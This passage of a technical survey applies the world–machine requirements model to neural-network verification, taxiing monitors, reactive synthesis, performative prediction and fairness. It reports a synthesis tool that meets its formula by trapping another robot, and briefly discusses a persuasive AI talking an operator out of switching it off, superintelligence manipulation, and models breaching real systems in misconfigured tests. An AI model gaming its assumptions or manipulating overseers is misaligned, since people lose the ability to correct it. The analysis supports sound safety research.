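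To prove that a network obeys a rule, the program searches for an input that breaks it. Each network has 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once the program fixes which units pass their number on, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and the search is easy. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try, so the program splits the problem into cases only when it has to. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input breaks the rule.

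The statement about the oncoming intruder held for all 42 networks tested. Another statement, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they gave up the property and kept the networks. For a different property, the program found an input on which a network disagreed with the table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

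A network that satisfies a property may still not ensure that the system meets its requirement. Two aircraft in the situation above are closing at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. The strongest advice, to turn at 3 degrees per second, moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. If they are at the same height, the network can satisfy the property while the aircraft come far closer than the 500 feet that Jeannin and colleagues required for ACAS X. The property also does not constrain the direction of the turn.

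The proof establishes part of S. The aircraft stay apart only if the network also gave good advice earlier, which other properties would have to cover. The argument also relies on assumptions in W that the proof does not establish, namely that the five numbers match the real distance, angles and speeds, that the aircraft turns as advised, and that the intruder does not turn the same way.

### What the tools handle in 2026

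*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) gives a good picture of such tools. It covers thirteen tools and 3,618 questions from an annual competition. Each question consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. The tests still include the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but only 18 questions are about it, and their time limits average 20 minutes.

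The tools may not be able to answer every question about a network on the list, and an unanswered question scores nothing. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) still judged that this kind of verification generally works only for networks of modest size.

The organisers also had to handle the difference between M and the actual computer. Many tools reason about a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but computers round. An input very close to the limit can therefore break a property on one computer and not on another. In 2026 the organisers accepted a counterexample to another tool's proof only if the network broke the property, with no tolerance, when they ran the network on that input using a fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that this rule makes the verdicts repeatable but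 does not settle which answer is right in such cases.

A typical question about an image network is whether its answer stays the same when each pixel of one photograph changes slightly. A proof of this for a photograph of a street does not cover a photograph of the same street in fog, because fog changes the pixels by much more.

One group of questions uses a network that draws camera pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, joined to a second network that examines them. The condition on the inputs can then be stated in terms of distance instead of pixels, which describes the world more directly. But an argument about a real car would need W to include the new assumption that the first network can draw every picture the real camera might take.

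### An aircraft that follows a line

Boeing developed an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it, and a controller steers accordingly. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

Nobody can describe every image the camera may take. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, therefore removed the camera and the network from the problem and worked out what the rest of the system needs from them:

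1. They modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion, in the simplest version with three ranges of position (left, centre and right) and three of heading.
2. They checked that the aircraft is safe if every estimate is right.
3. They then allowed any estimate at any moment, and found all the sequences of estimates that lead to a violation.
4. They ruled out those sequences and no others.

The result is the *weakest assumption*. The modelled aircraft stays safe if and only if the camera and network satisfy it.

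Suppose the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and pointing further right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning right would exceed the angle limit, so the controller has to turn left. It turns left for three of the nine possible estimates, so the network can safely give any of the three, although two are wrong. If the aircraft is on the line and pointing along it, any single estimate is safe, because there is time to correct a mistake. An accuracy score would count all these harmless errors against the network.

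Engineers have derived this requirement for the network from the requirement for the aircraft, and the researchers' industrial partner uses it to work out what to demand of the network. Testers can check it on images for which they know the aircraft's true position. Nobody knows the true position during operation, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated a stricter assumption about the estimates alone. It can be used as a monitor that aborts when the estimates violate it. With 303 possible estimates, the stricter assumption has only 301 states.

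In the model, the estimates determine the steering commands and the commands determine where the aircraft goes. The monitor therefore in effect calculates the aircraft's position from its starting point, without comparing the estimates with the taxiway. This protects the aircraft from a bad network, but makes the guarantee depend entirely on the model of the aircraft's motion. If the aircraft slides to the right on ice, the monitor's calculation does not change.

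A monitor also can't make a poor network useful. Păsăreanu and colleagues used 11,108 images to estimate how often the network makes each mistake. The chance that the monitor has aborted approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

### Probabilities that depend on the light

Engineers can also use such estimates to calculate how likely the aircraft is to stray from the line. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for TaxiNet by replacing the camera and the network with a table that gives, for each true position, the probability of each estimate the network could produce. The probabilities come from a collection of images, so W now includes the claim that the aircraft will meet conditions like those in the images.

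Watson and colleagues show how much depends on this claim. They divided the images into bright and dark ones, and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the chance that the aircraft strays too far from the line during 40 steps, if it is more than 90% likely to start on the line and pointing along it:

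| Light in the first 20 steps | Light in the last 20 steps | Highest chance of straying |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times the figure for a bright taxiway and slightly more than half the figure for a dark one. It would be right for an airport where each step was randomly bright or dark, in the same proportions as in the collection.

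They also derive a limit that holds for any order of light and dark. If the chance of straying is at most ε in each stretch, then after k stretches it is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε = 5% and ten stretches, this is about 40%. The researchers have to check that the aircraft's likely position at the end of each stretch still meets the conditions they assumed at its start. The formula removes the order of the conditions from W, but W still has to list every condition (the list omits snow, for example), and the images for each must be representative.

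The model also treats the network's mistakes as independent once the position and the light are known. A shadow that misleads the network in one image will probably mislead it in the next, so real mistakes may come in runs. The aircraft can recover more easily from one wrong turn than from several in a row.

### Failures inside and outside the operating conditions

Developers of automated vehicles usually state an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the system should work, such as city streets without snow. This limits what W has to cover, but it also adds the assumption that the vehicle will not be used outside those conditions.

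*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called REAL, which starts from W, S ⊢ R (with D written for W) and treats W as a range of situations to explore. The example is a simulated car that has to brake for pedestrians, using a network trained on a general collection of images. Rules define the possible scenarios by combining a pedestrian, surroundings and behaviour, for instance a child who crosses from the left in fog. A search program favours scenarios in which the car hits the pedestrian, brakes late or brakes unnecessarily.

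When the car fails, the team checks whether the scenario lies inside the operational design domain. If it does, the failure is *valid*, and the team looks for the obstacle behind it. Otherwise the failure is *spurious* and shows only that the scenario violated an assumption. The researchers counted failures in 50% fog as valid because people drive in it, but took those in extreme fog as a sign that they had not stated the limits of W clearly enough.

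There are three ways to repair the argument after a valid failure:

| What changes | Example | What it costs or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| S | Train on more images of children, or brake gently when the network is unsure | The team has to collect data, or passengers put up with more braking |
| R | Promise full braking only when the network is confident, and gentler braking otherwise | People get less than they asked for |
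| W | State that the car drives only when visibility is above a limit | Somebody or something keeps the car off the road in thicker fog |

Excluding thick fog from the domain assumptions W does not change how the car behaves. A collision in fog no longer counts against the argument that the car meets its requirements, but the pedestrian is still hurt unless something stops the car from driving in those conditions. A team could dismiss any failure by narrowing W in this way, so a reviewer should ask what keeps the car within the assumed conditions.

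In the simulations, the original car consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. It sometimes failed to brake for adults at short distances, in bright clothing or in fog. The researchers tried four changes to S:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger network | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 marked examples of children | In scenarios that had always ended in a collision, none did in normal weather, and successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
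| Further training on 50 of the failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures continued |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence and full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger network's late braking to slower processing, since it needs 7.2 milliseconds per image instead of 5.6. A car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra time, so this can hardly be the whole explanation. The 1,000 examples came from the same simulator as the tests, so the success is weak evidence that the system would work for children on real roads. With only 25 runs, the last result is consistent with a true collision rate anywhere between about 1% and 26%. The researchers also do not report how often that car brakes unnecessarily.

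They conclude that the car needs coordinated changes to the data, the network, the control rules and the requirements. Their figures support this only weakly, because further training on children alone prevented the collisions it targeted. They acknowledge that they did not compare REAL with another method and that no real stakeholders took part. The experiments still show how a test result can lead to an explicit assumption, such as that a pedestrian is large enough in the image to detect.

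### A model of the world for advanced AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a similar argument for AI systems in general. It requires a *world model*, which describes how the AI system and its surroundings affect each other; a *safety specification*, which states a property that people want; and a *verifier*. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a limit on the probability of harm, that the system satisfies the safety specification according to the world model. The world model corresponds to W. Despite its name, the safety specification usually corresponds to R, since many such properties concern the world. In the reference model's terms, the verifier has to show that W ∧ M ∧ P ⇒ R, so nobody has to write S.

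The world model needs only enough detail for the safety specification and the setting where people use the system, and where feasible it should allow for more than will actually happen. For example, it might assume that braking deceleration is anywhere from 4 to 10 metres per second squared, rather than exactly 8. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn such models as they act, in a form that a verifier can analyse. The systems would measure the model's error and correct departures from what people specified. The proposal combines techniques that researchers have so far demonstrated only separately.

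The main objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the world model, and nobody knows how to write or train one that covers everything a capable AI system might affect. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that accurate predictions are not enough, because errors in the model can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates itself. A system that plans with a model also tends to pick actions the model is too optimistic about, and its actions may change the surroundings the model describes. Supporters can reply that the model needs to cover only the effects that matter to the safety specification, that it can err on the side of caution, and that the system can compare it with what actually happens. This is a good answer for a braking car, because engineers can list what affects its stopping distance. It is much weaker for a requirement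 such as "do not cause serious harm to people", because working out which effects matter is most of the problem, and comparing the model with past events may not reveal what happens when the system does something new.

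## When the machine can change the facts it relies on

A domain assumption is indicative, which means that it holds whatever the machine does. This is plausible for a zoo turnstile, but less so for a program that sets interest rates, recommends news or steers a robot through a corridor that people also use, because such a program can affect whether its own assumptions are true.

Even if the machine can change the facts it relies on, the domain assumptions (W) and the specification (S) still entail the requirements (R). But the developers lose their grounds for believing W. For example, if a hospital checked before installing a patient monitor that a nurse was always within earshot, those checks are evidence only about the ward without the monitor.

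A system can also undermine W by working well. Once the monitor works, the hospital's requirement becomes indicative, a fact about the ward that other people can rely on. The manager who draws up the rota may decide that one nurse is enough at night, since the buzzer will call her. One of two nurses could always stay near the station, but a nurse working alone leaves it empty whenever she is busy at the far end of the ward. By relying on R, the manager has made false an assumption that R depends on, although the monitor behaves exactly as before.

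Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs change, described the general problem in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980). He distinguished programs that a fixed specification defines completely from *E-programs*, which mechanise a human or social activity such as air traffic control. An E-program becomes part of the world it models, so its designers would have to predict the effects of installing it to describe that world correctly. Once people have the program, they also change how they work and then want something different from it. Lehman concluded that such a program becomes less and less useful unless people keep changing it.

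Jackson and Zave take the environment as fixed and make the machine fit it, whereas Feather, Fickas and Helm design the environment along with the machine. They consider both approaches legitimate. Lehman's programs fit neither description well, because their environment changes without anyone designing the change.

### Winning by making W false

The problem takes an exact form in *reactive synthesis*, in which a tool generates a program from a description of what the program should achieve. The tool treats the program and its environment as two players in a game that never ends. The program wins if the whole game satisfies

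W ⇒ R

where W contains the assumptions about the environment and R the guarantees. Researchers still use this condition, for example in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026). GR(1) is a widely used class of specifications, which consist of rules that must always hold and conditions that must come true again and again.

The program satisfies the implication W ⇒ R if W and R are both true, but also if W is false. In the vacuous proofs of earlier sections, the premises could never all be true. Here they could all be true, but the program prevents that. Relative consistency would exclude such programs, but it would also exclude the turnstile. A hospital that buys a monitor wants R, and relies on W only as a reason to expect R. A synthesis tool is given only the implication, so a program that makes W false counts as a success.

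Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises the club's owners a win if no player gets injured. He can keep his promise by training the team well, or by injuring one of his own players shortly before the end.

They also give a small formal example in which a program must answer every request at the next step. The assumptions are that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before getting an answer. A program that never answers satisfies the implication from assumptions to requirement, because after the first request, a user who asks again breaks the second assumption and one who never asks again breaks the first.

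GR(1) tools exclude this program because they check which side breaks a rule first, and here the program fails to answer before the user breaks any rule. But if the program only has to answer "eventually", it does not break its rule at any particular moment, so it wins again. This is another reason to give every goal a deadline, as Letier and van Lamsweerde recommend.

### Two robots in a maze

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows that real tools produce such programs. Two robots, A and B, share a maze of six cells, and the tool has to write the program for A.

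| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | A's goal | Passage | B's goal |
| Lower row | B's goal, where B starts | Passage | A's goal, where A starts |

Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so the robots can change rows only in the middle. They move at most one cell at a time and cannot enter an occupied cell. The requirement is that A keeps visiting both of its goals. No program can achieve this if B stops in the middle permanently. The designers therefore assume that B also keeps visiting both of its goals, so it always leaves the middle eventually.

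A sensible program waits until B has reached its upper goal, takes A up through the middle, and does the same in reverse on the way back. Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to a synthesis tool called slugs, which produced a program that instead drives A into the lower left cell once B has gone to the upper row, and keeps it there. B can then never return to its goal there, so the assumption about B is false and the implication is true, even though A never reaches its own upper goal. If B is slow to set off, A parks in the middle instead.

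The standard algorithm produced a blocking program for all five maze sizes tested. For a maze with 20 rows, the blocking program had 64 states, compared with 5,799 for one that let both robots reach their goals. Blocking programs can be very small because a parked robot makes no more moves, so a search for the simplest program that satisfies the formula is likely to find one. When the researchers changed the rules so that B could move two cells at a time and jump over A, blocking was impossible and the standard algorithm produced programs of a more ordinary size.

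### Conditions on the assumption and on the program

One remedy is to restrict which statements may appear in W. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) study what designers should assume when no program can meet a requirement unaided. One of their examples, restated with a lamp and a button, requires that the lamp stay on until somebody presses the button, and that somebody eventually press it. The program cannot press the button, so the designers could assume that somebody will. Formally, they could also assume that the lamp is on at some moment, because the program could then make the assumption false by keeping the lamp off forever.

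To exclude the second assumption, Chatterjee and colleagues require that the environment be able to keep W true whatever the program does. Under this requirement, a computer can check whether W is "indicative" by solving the game with the roles swapped.

The condition is strict. It rules out the assumption about B, because A can block B, yet A cannot reach its goals without some assumption of that kind. Bloem and colleagues call a similar condition "rather strong". But the condition is also weak in one respect, because it ensures only that the environment can keep W true, not that it will.

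Chatterjee and colleagues also want W to assume as little as possible, but they show that there may be no single weakest assumption. Suppose that the lamp must either stay on until somebody presses button 1 or stay off until somebody presses button 2. Assuming that somebody will press button 1 is enough, and so is assuming that somebody will press button 2. Assuming only that somebody will press one or the other is not enough, because the program could not determine whether to switch on the lamp. The designers therefore have to choose which button press to rely on.

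Majumdar and colleagues instead require that, at every point in a run, the program leaves the environment some way to satisfy its assumptions from then on. They call such a program *non-conflicting*. Nobody can check this by watching a single run, since it concerns what could still happen. Their algorithm finds the sensible program for the maze, but it took 201 seconds for the version with 20 rows, compared with 21 for the standard algorithm.

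The condition relies on B being able to take whichever route A leaves open. Suppose A is waiting in the middle for B to reach its upper goal. B can still get there, so the program is non-conflicting. But if B first has to go back to the lower left to recharge its battery, A is in its way, and both may wait forever. The designers have replaced the assumption that B keeps visiting its goals with the assumption that B can reach them by the routes in their model.

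By itself, the implication W ⇒ R ensures only the first of four goals that Bloem and colleagues set for a good system, and Majumdar and colleagues' condition adds part of the last:

- Be correct: satisfy R whenever W is true.
- Don't be lazy: satisfy R as well as possible even when W is false.
- Never give up: if R cannot be ensured in every case, try to satisfy it in the cases where that is possible.
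- Cooperate: allow or help the environment to make W true.

Their example of laziness is a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the assumption W is false, and a program can satisfy the implication while serving none of them. A program that can make W false can therefore satisfy the implication without meeting any of its requirements.

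The researchers also number the possible outcomes to show how the implication ranks them and how a cooperative system should. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| W | R | Score under "if W then R" | Cooperative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1 | 1 |
| False | True | 1 | 0.75 |
| True | False | 0 | 0.25 |
| False | False | 1 | 0 |

The parked robot belongs in the bottom row, which is a complete success by one measure and the worst possible result by the other. Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches to synthesis and found none that met all four goals. Later work in this direction includes *Admissibility Over Winning* (2024), which presents robot strategies that cooperate where possible and needs no assumption about the other player's goals.

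### Predictions that change what they predict

A program that learns from data relies on the assumption that new cases will resemble its training examples. Its own predictions can make this false. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants its model predicts are likely to default. The higher rate makes them more likely to default.

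Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that results from using the model θ. Ordinary machine learning treats D as the same for every θ, which is the statistical form of assuming that facts about the world hold whatever the machine does. If D varies with θ, a model can be best in two senses. Let L(θ′, D(θ)) be the average error of model θ′ on the cases that result from using θ.

- A model θ is *stable* if L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ)) for every θ′. No other model would do better on the cases that this one causes.
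- A model θ is *optimal* if L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ′)) for every θ′. No other model would do better on the cases that it would cause itself.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same formula works for loans, here with invented numbers. Suppose a bank lends to a riskier group and a safer group. If it predicts a 50% default rate for everyone, 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group default. Each 10-point change in the bank's prediction for a group moves that group's actual default rate 2 points in the same direction.

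| Model | Predicted rate, riskier group | Actual rate, riskier group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

If the bank retrains the first model on the new data, the model predicts 74%, which raises the actual rate to 74.8%. Further retraining brings both figures closer to 75%, where the data match the model's prediction and the bank has no reason to change the model.

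The optimal model has the smallest error because it overstates the risk. Predicting 83% pushes more of the riskier group into default, and outcomes are easier to predict when more people in a group have the same one. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, so a bank that wanted its customers to repay their loans would have to include that goal in its measure of error.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down if the measure of error has a suitable shape and small changes to the model have only small effects on the world. They also prove that it may not settle if any of their conditions is missing. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a large class of learning algorithms reaches stability without these restrictions.

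Economists had worried about such effects for much longer. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the question back to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can allow for the reaction it causes and still be right. Perdomo shows that a program can always find such predictions efficiently, but that they can be useless.

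For example, suppose a school's program predicts that every pupil has a 50% chance of failing. The teachers cannot tell who needs help, so they spread their time thinly, and half of the pupils fail more or less at random. The prediction is exactly right, and no other prediction would have done better on these results. If the program had identified the struggling pupils, the teachers could have helped them and most might have passed. In the framework's terms, a stable model makes the assumption about the data true, but the requirements may still not be met.

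The definitions also don't address whether the bank should use a model at all because, as *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out, they cover only worlds in which some model is in use. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) goes further and rejects the search for an equilibrium. It treats influence on the world as normal in applied machine learning and calls for continuing work by the institutions that use the models. This is sound advice for a bank, but someone there still has to decide whether a given effect is acceptable, and an estimate of D is useful for that decision.

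### When the facts are about people

The bank's model changes what its customers do. A program that chooses what people read or hear can also change what they want, which is what R describes. Perdomo and colleagues mention recommendations, which shape people's preferences and therefore what they consume.

Suppose that a music service promises its listeners songs they like. The program can look for songs that match a listener's taste, or it can play her similar songs until her taste is narrow enough to match easily. She likes what she hears in both cases. To separate them, the designers need a designation for "likes", and every obvious candidate has a flaw:

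| Recognition rule | Flaw |
|---|---|
| What she likes when the song plays | The program can satisfy the requirement by changing her taste |
| What she liked when she joined | Every new interest counts as a failure |
| What she would like now if she had never joined | Nobody can observe it |

The machine can also affect whether expectations about people hold. The argument that an AI system is safe may rely on the expectation that an operator will switch it off if it misbehaves. This expectation meets Chatterjee and colleagues' condition, since the operator can press the switch whatever the system does. But a persuasive system might convince her that nothing is wrong, making the expectation false although nothing prevented her from acting.

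Kaindl and Ferdigg (2020), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, apply requirements engineering to *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI system with abilities far beyond those of humans. They expect these abilities might include persuasion and social manipulation. They distinguish giving requirements to such a system from writing requirements for the people who build it.

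Kaindl and Ferdigg doubt that anyone can write a perfect specification. An instruction such as "make paperclips" leaves out nearly everything that people care about, as did King Midas's wish that everything he touched should turn to gold. A formal language would remove some ambiguity, but somebody must still connect the word "paperclip" to objects in the world. Kaindl and Ferdigg also know of no general method for making a specification complete. A malevolent system might not follow even a perfect specification.

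For the second task, they take two groups of methods from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Capability control* limits what the system can do, for instance by confining it or installing tripwires. *Motivation selection* shapes what the system tries to achieve. They think existing methods can probably express the first group as constraints, but the second would require extending the theory so that the system itself can have changing goals. They warn that safety standards such as the car industry's ISO 26262 concentrate on functions that fail, whereas a superintelligent system could create hazards even when every function works.

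The paper is a short proposal, and its planned survey of what people want from such a system had not yet taken place. It is also too optimistic about capability control. Engineers can write "the system stays inside its enclosure" as a constraint, but the argument that it will do so relies on assumptions about the enclosure and its guards, and a system with the abilities the paper lists could make those assumptions false.

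### Duties, limits and models of influence

Designers can respond by requiring the machine to keep W true, as Jackson and Zave did when they required the turnstile's machine to alternate its signals. This was easy because the machine controls those signals completely. Such a requirement can be dangerous when W is about people or other robots. If the patient monitor had to ensure that a nurse was always within earshot, and it also controlled the ward's door locks, it could lock her in.

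A duty not to prevent W is safer, and it is roughly what Majumdar and colleagues require. The duty fails when the designers have overlooked something that the others need, such as a place to recharge. It is also hard to state for a program that gives advice, because such a program cannot avoid influencing people. The designers would need a rule that an observer could use to distinguish giving someone a good reason from manipulating them.

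Designers can also limit what the machine can affect, so that W is indicative again. They could bar robot A from the lower left cell, where it blocked B. But A could still park in the middle, and they cannot bar it from there because it has to pass through to do its job. More useful machines usually have to affect more of the world.

A limit is also a claim about the world, and it can be false. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The safety of such a test depends on the assumption that everything the model can reach belongs to the test. The misconfiguration, rather than the models' actions, seems to have made this part of W false. A false assumption about a boundary does little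 harm when the machine can do little, but these models were capable enough for it to matter.

The remaining possibility is to describe W as a function of the machine's behaviour, as D(θ) does. Jackson and Zave's statement that nobody can push the barrier while it is locked already has this form. It mentions something the machine does but holds whatever the machine does. In the maze, the designers could assume that B eventually leaves the middle unless A blocks its way. Parking A would then no longer make the assumption false, so the tool would have to find a program that gets A to its goals.

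This accounts for the machine's effect on the facts, but the designers have to know the function. A bank learns D only for the models it has used. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always has the same effect, which is false if borrowers gradually learn what raises their scores. For a very capable agent, the function would have to cover actions that nobody has seen it take, including ones its designers would not have thought of.

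The responses can make up for some of one another's weaknesses. A bank can estimate how its interest rates affect defaults, cap the rates in case the estimate is wrong, and lend to a small random group without using the model. That group shows what happens when there is no model, which the definitions of stable and optimal models leave out. The music service could also withhold recommendations from a random group, but those listeners would still hear what their friends play them, and musicians may already be writing songs to suit the recommendations.

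## Objections to a clean boundary between software and society

Somebody has to decide what R contains and where the machine ends before anyone can argue from W and S to R. Several critics, some of them drawing on sociology, think these decisions are the hard part, and that a diagram separating the machine from the world makes them look easier than they are.

### Requirements that emerge from negotiation

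In the turnstile example, the zoo already knows what it wants. Jackson and Zave say that determining the requirements is the customer's prerogative. The computer scientist Joseph Goguen thought that large projects rarely start with a customer who knows what it wants. In a 1994 chapter he argued that requirements emerge from dealings among users, managers and analysts, so an analyst cannot simply collect them. *Semiotics, Compassion and Value-Centered Design* cites the chapter for a definition of requirements analysis as reconciling what is desirable with what is possible. Bergman, King and Lyytinen go further and describe the requirements for large systems as the product of a political decision process.

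Goguen (1992), in *The Dry and the Wet*, distinguishes "dry" information, which is formal and means the same in any setting, from "wet" information, which depends on the situation. Goguen and Luqi (1995), in *Formal Methods and Social Context in Software Development*, list six qualities of social events that make information about them wet. The examples here apply them to nurses answering the buzzer of the patient monitor:

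| Quality | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | A group produces the event together | Two nurses exchange a glance and settle who will go |
| Local | It belongs to a particular time and place | At the change of shift, both teams think the other will answer |
| Contingent | Its meaning depends on what has happened before | After three false alarms, the fourth means "the sensor has slipped again" |
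| Embodied | It depends on bodies and where they are | A nurse in sterile gloves cannot press a button |
| Open | Any account of it may need revision | A later study finds a habit that nobody had mentioned |
| Vague | People spell out only as much as is useful | "Keep an eye on bed four" |

Goguen and Luqi conclude that nobody can formalise requirements completely. Their *retrospective hypothesis* is that people know what the requirements really are only when the system is working successfully in its organisation.

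They test these ideas on financial dealing rooms, where dealers scribbled each deal on a paper ticket. Errors were common and could be extremely costly. Most systems built to automate this had failed, and some angry dealers had thrown the equipment at the wall. One group then proposed voice recognition, reasoning that dealers use a small vocabulary. Officially, a deal has only six parts: the stock or other instrument, the quantity, the date, the buyer, the seller and the price.

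Researchers videotaped dealers at work in several rooms and concluded that voice recognition could not support the way the dealers interacted. They also found that the official description left out the fact that dealers often negotiate several deals as a package, for example buying a stock in one market, selling it in another and exchanging the currency. A program could record all six parts of every deal correctly without recording that these three deals belong together.

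Goguen and Luqi say the study potentially saved about a million pounds in prototyping and testing. Nobody built the system, so it isn't certain that it would have failed. The case also fits poorly with the retrospective hypothesis, because the researchers learned something important about the requirements before any system was working. The hypothesis is more plausible as a claim about the complete requirements than about each requirement.

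Jackson would accept much of this, since he holds that formal descriptions of the world are approximate and that engineers often improve a requirement by building something and trying it out. Goguen did not reject formal description either. He wrote a formal specification of the Henley Regatta, a series of boat races, in which each heat has one winning boat. At the real regatta, officials negotiate disagreements. Using Jackson's designations, the analyst can connect the specification to the real event by writing that the winner is whichever crew the officials declare to have won. The formal term then has a clear meaning without anyone having to formalise how the officials decide.

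However, a designation cannot settle disagreements about what to require. Suppose the dealers want the software to record packages, while their accounts department wants it to record each deal separately. The analyst can write either requirement precisely and derive a specification that satisfies W, S ⊢ R, so the formula is no basis for choosing between them.

### People do not simply follow procedures

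Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, raised a related objection in her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*. She argued that people use a plan as one resource among others while they work out what to do in their situation, rather than carrying it out as a computer carries out a program.

Lucy Suchman studied people using a photocopier with a computerised help system, which chose its instructions by assuming that they were following a certain plan. The system could detect only actions that changed the state of the copier, so it had no access to what users said to each other, for instance. When users did something for their own reasons that produced the same signal as the next step in the plan, the system carried on as if they had understood.

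The objection applies to expectations. Suppose the hospital's rota requires one nurse to stay near the station. She hears a confused patient climbing out of bed at the far end of the ward and runs to stop him from falling. She has done her job well, but the assumption that she is within earshot is now false.

Jackson answers that a nurse is a biddable domain, so the designers can ask her to comply but cannot rely on her to do so. This allows for disobedience, but Suchman's point is also about what counts as obedience. A nurse working in the bay next to the station may be "near" it on a quiet night but not when the television is on. She has to interpret the instruction each time, and may interpret it differently from the person who wrote it.

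The designers could instead assume a result, such as a nurse reaching the bed within 60 seconds in 98% of cases. They would not have to describe how nurses organise their work, and the hospital could check the assumption by counting. Goguen and Luqi would be wary of the figure, because they argue that ordinary statistical methods are not valid where events depend on their context. If nurses become slower after false alarms, for example, late responses will cluster around a faulty sensor. The ward could reach 98% over a year and still have a night when nobody came in time. A separate count for the hours after a false alarm would show the clustering, but somebody would have to think of the cause before making that count.

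### A fairness guarantee and a judge

Researchers in machine learning have proposed many mathematical definitions of fairness, along with programs that satisfy them. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that such guarantees often cover too little. They describe five traps, each of which has a counterpart in the world–machine view:

| Trap | What the designers do | Counterpart |
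|---|---|---|
| Framing | Prove that a model is fair without describing the people who act on its output | W lacks a statement that the argument needs |
| Portability | Reuse a tool in a different social setting | W was true in the old setting and is false in the new one |
| Formalism | Replace a disputed concept with a formula | R does not express what people mean |
| Ripple effect | Ignore how the tool changes the people around it | The machine makes W false |
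| Solutionism | Never ask whether the problem needs technology | Nobody compares the machine with having no machine |

Their main example is a program that helps judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial. It estimates the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. Suppose its developers promise that it will not lead to a large difference between two racial groups. The argument could be:

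- R: the proportions of the two groups whom judges detain differ by at most 5 percentage points.
- S: the proportions for whom the program recommends detention differ by at most 5 percentage points.
- W: judges detain exactly those defendants for whom the program recommends it.

The requirement R follows from the specification S and the domain assumptions W, but Selbst and colleagues point out that judges do not consistently follow such recommendations. Suppose, for example, that 20% of each group get a high risk score. Another 30% of group A and 15% of group B get a medium score, and the rest get a low one. The program recommends detention only for high scores, so it recommends detention at the same rate for both groups.

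| What the judge does | Group A detained | Group B detained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the program | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Also detains everyone with a medium score | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| Releases half of group B's high scorers but follows the program otherwise | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

The judge in the second row treats people with the same score alike but still produces the largest difference. She has in effect moved the threshold from the one the developers' guarantee covered. The program meets S in all three cases.

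The developers could replace W with a weaker assumption, that judges depart from the recommendation in at most a proportion p of the cases in each group. Departures can then raise or lower each group's detention rate by at most p. If the recommendations differ by g, the detention rates differ by at most

g + 2p

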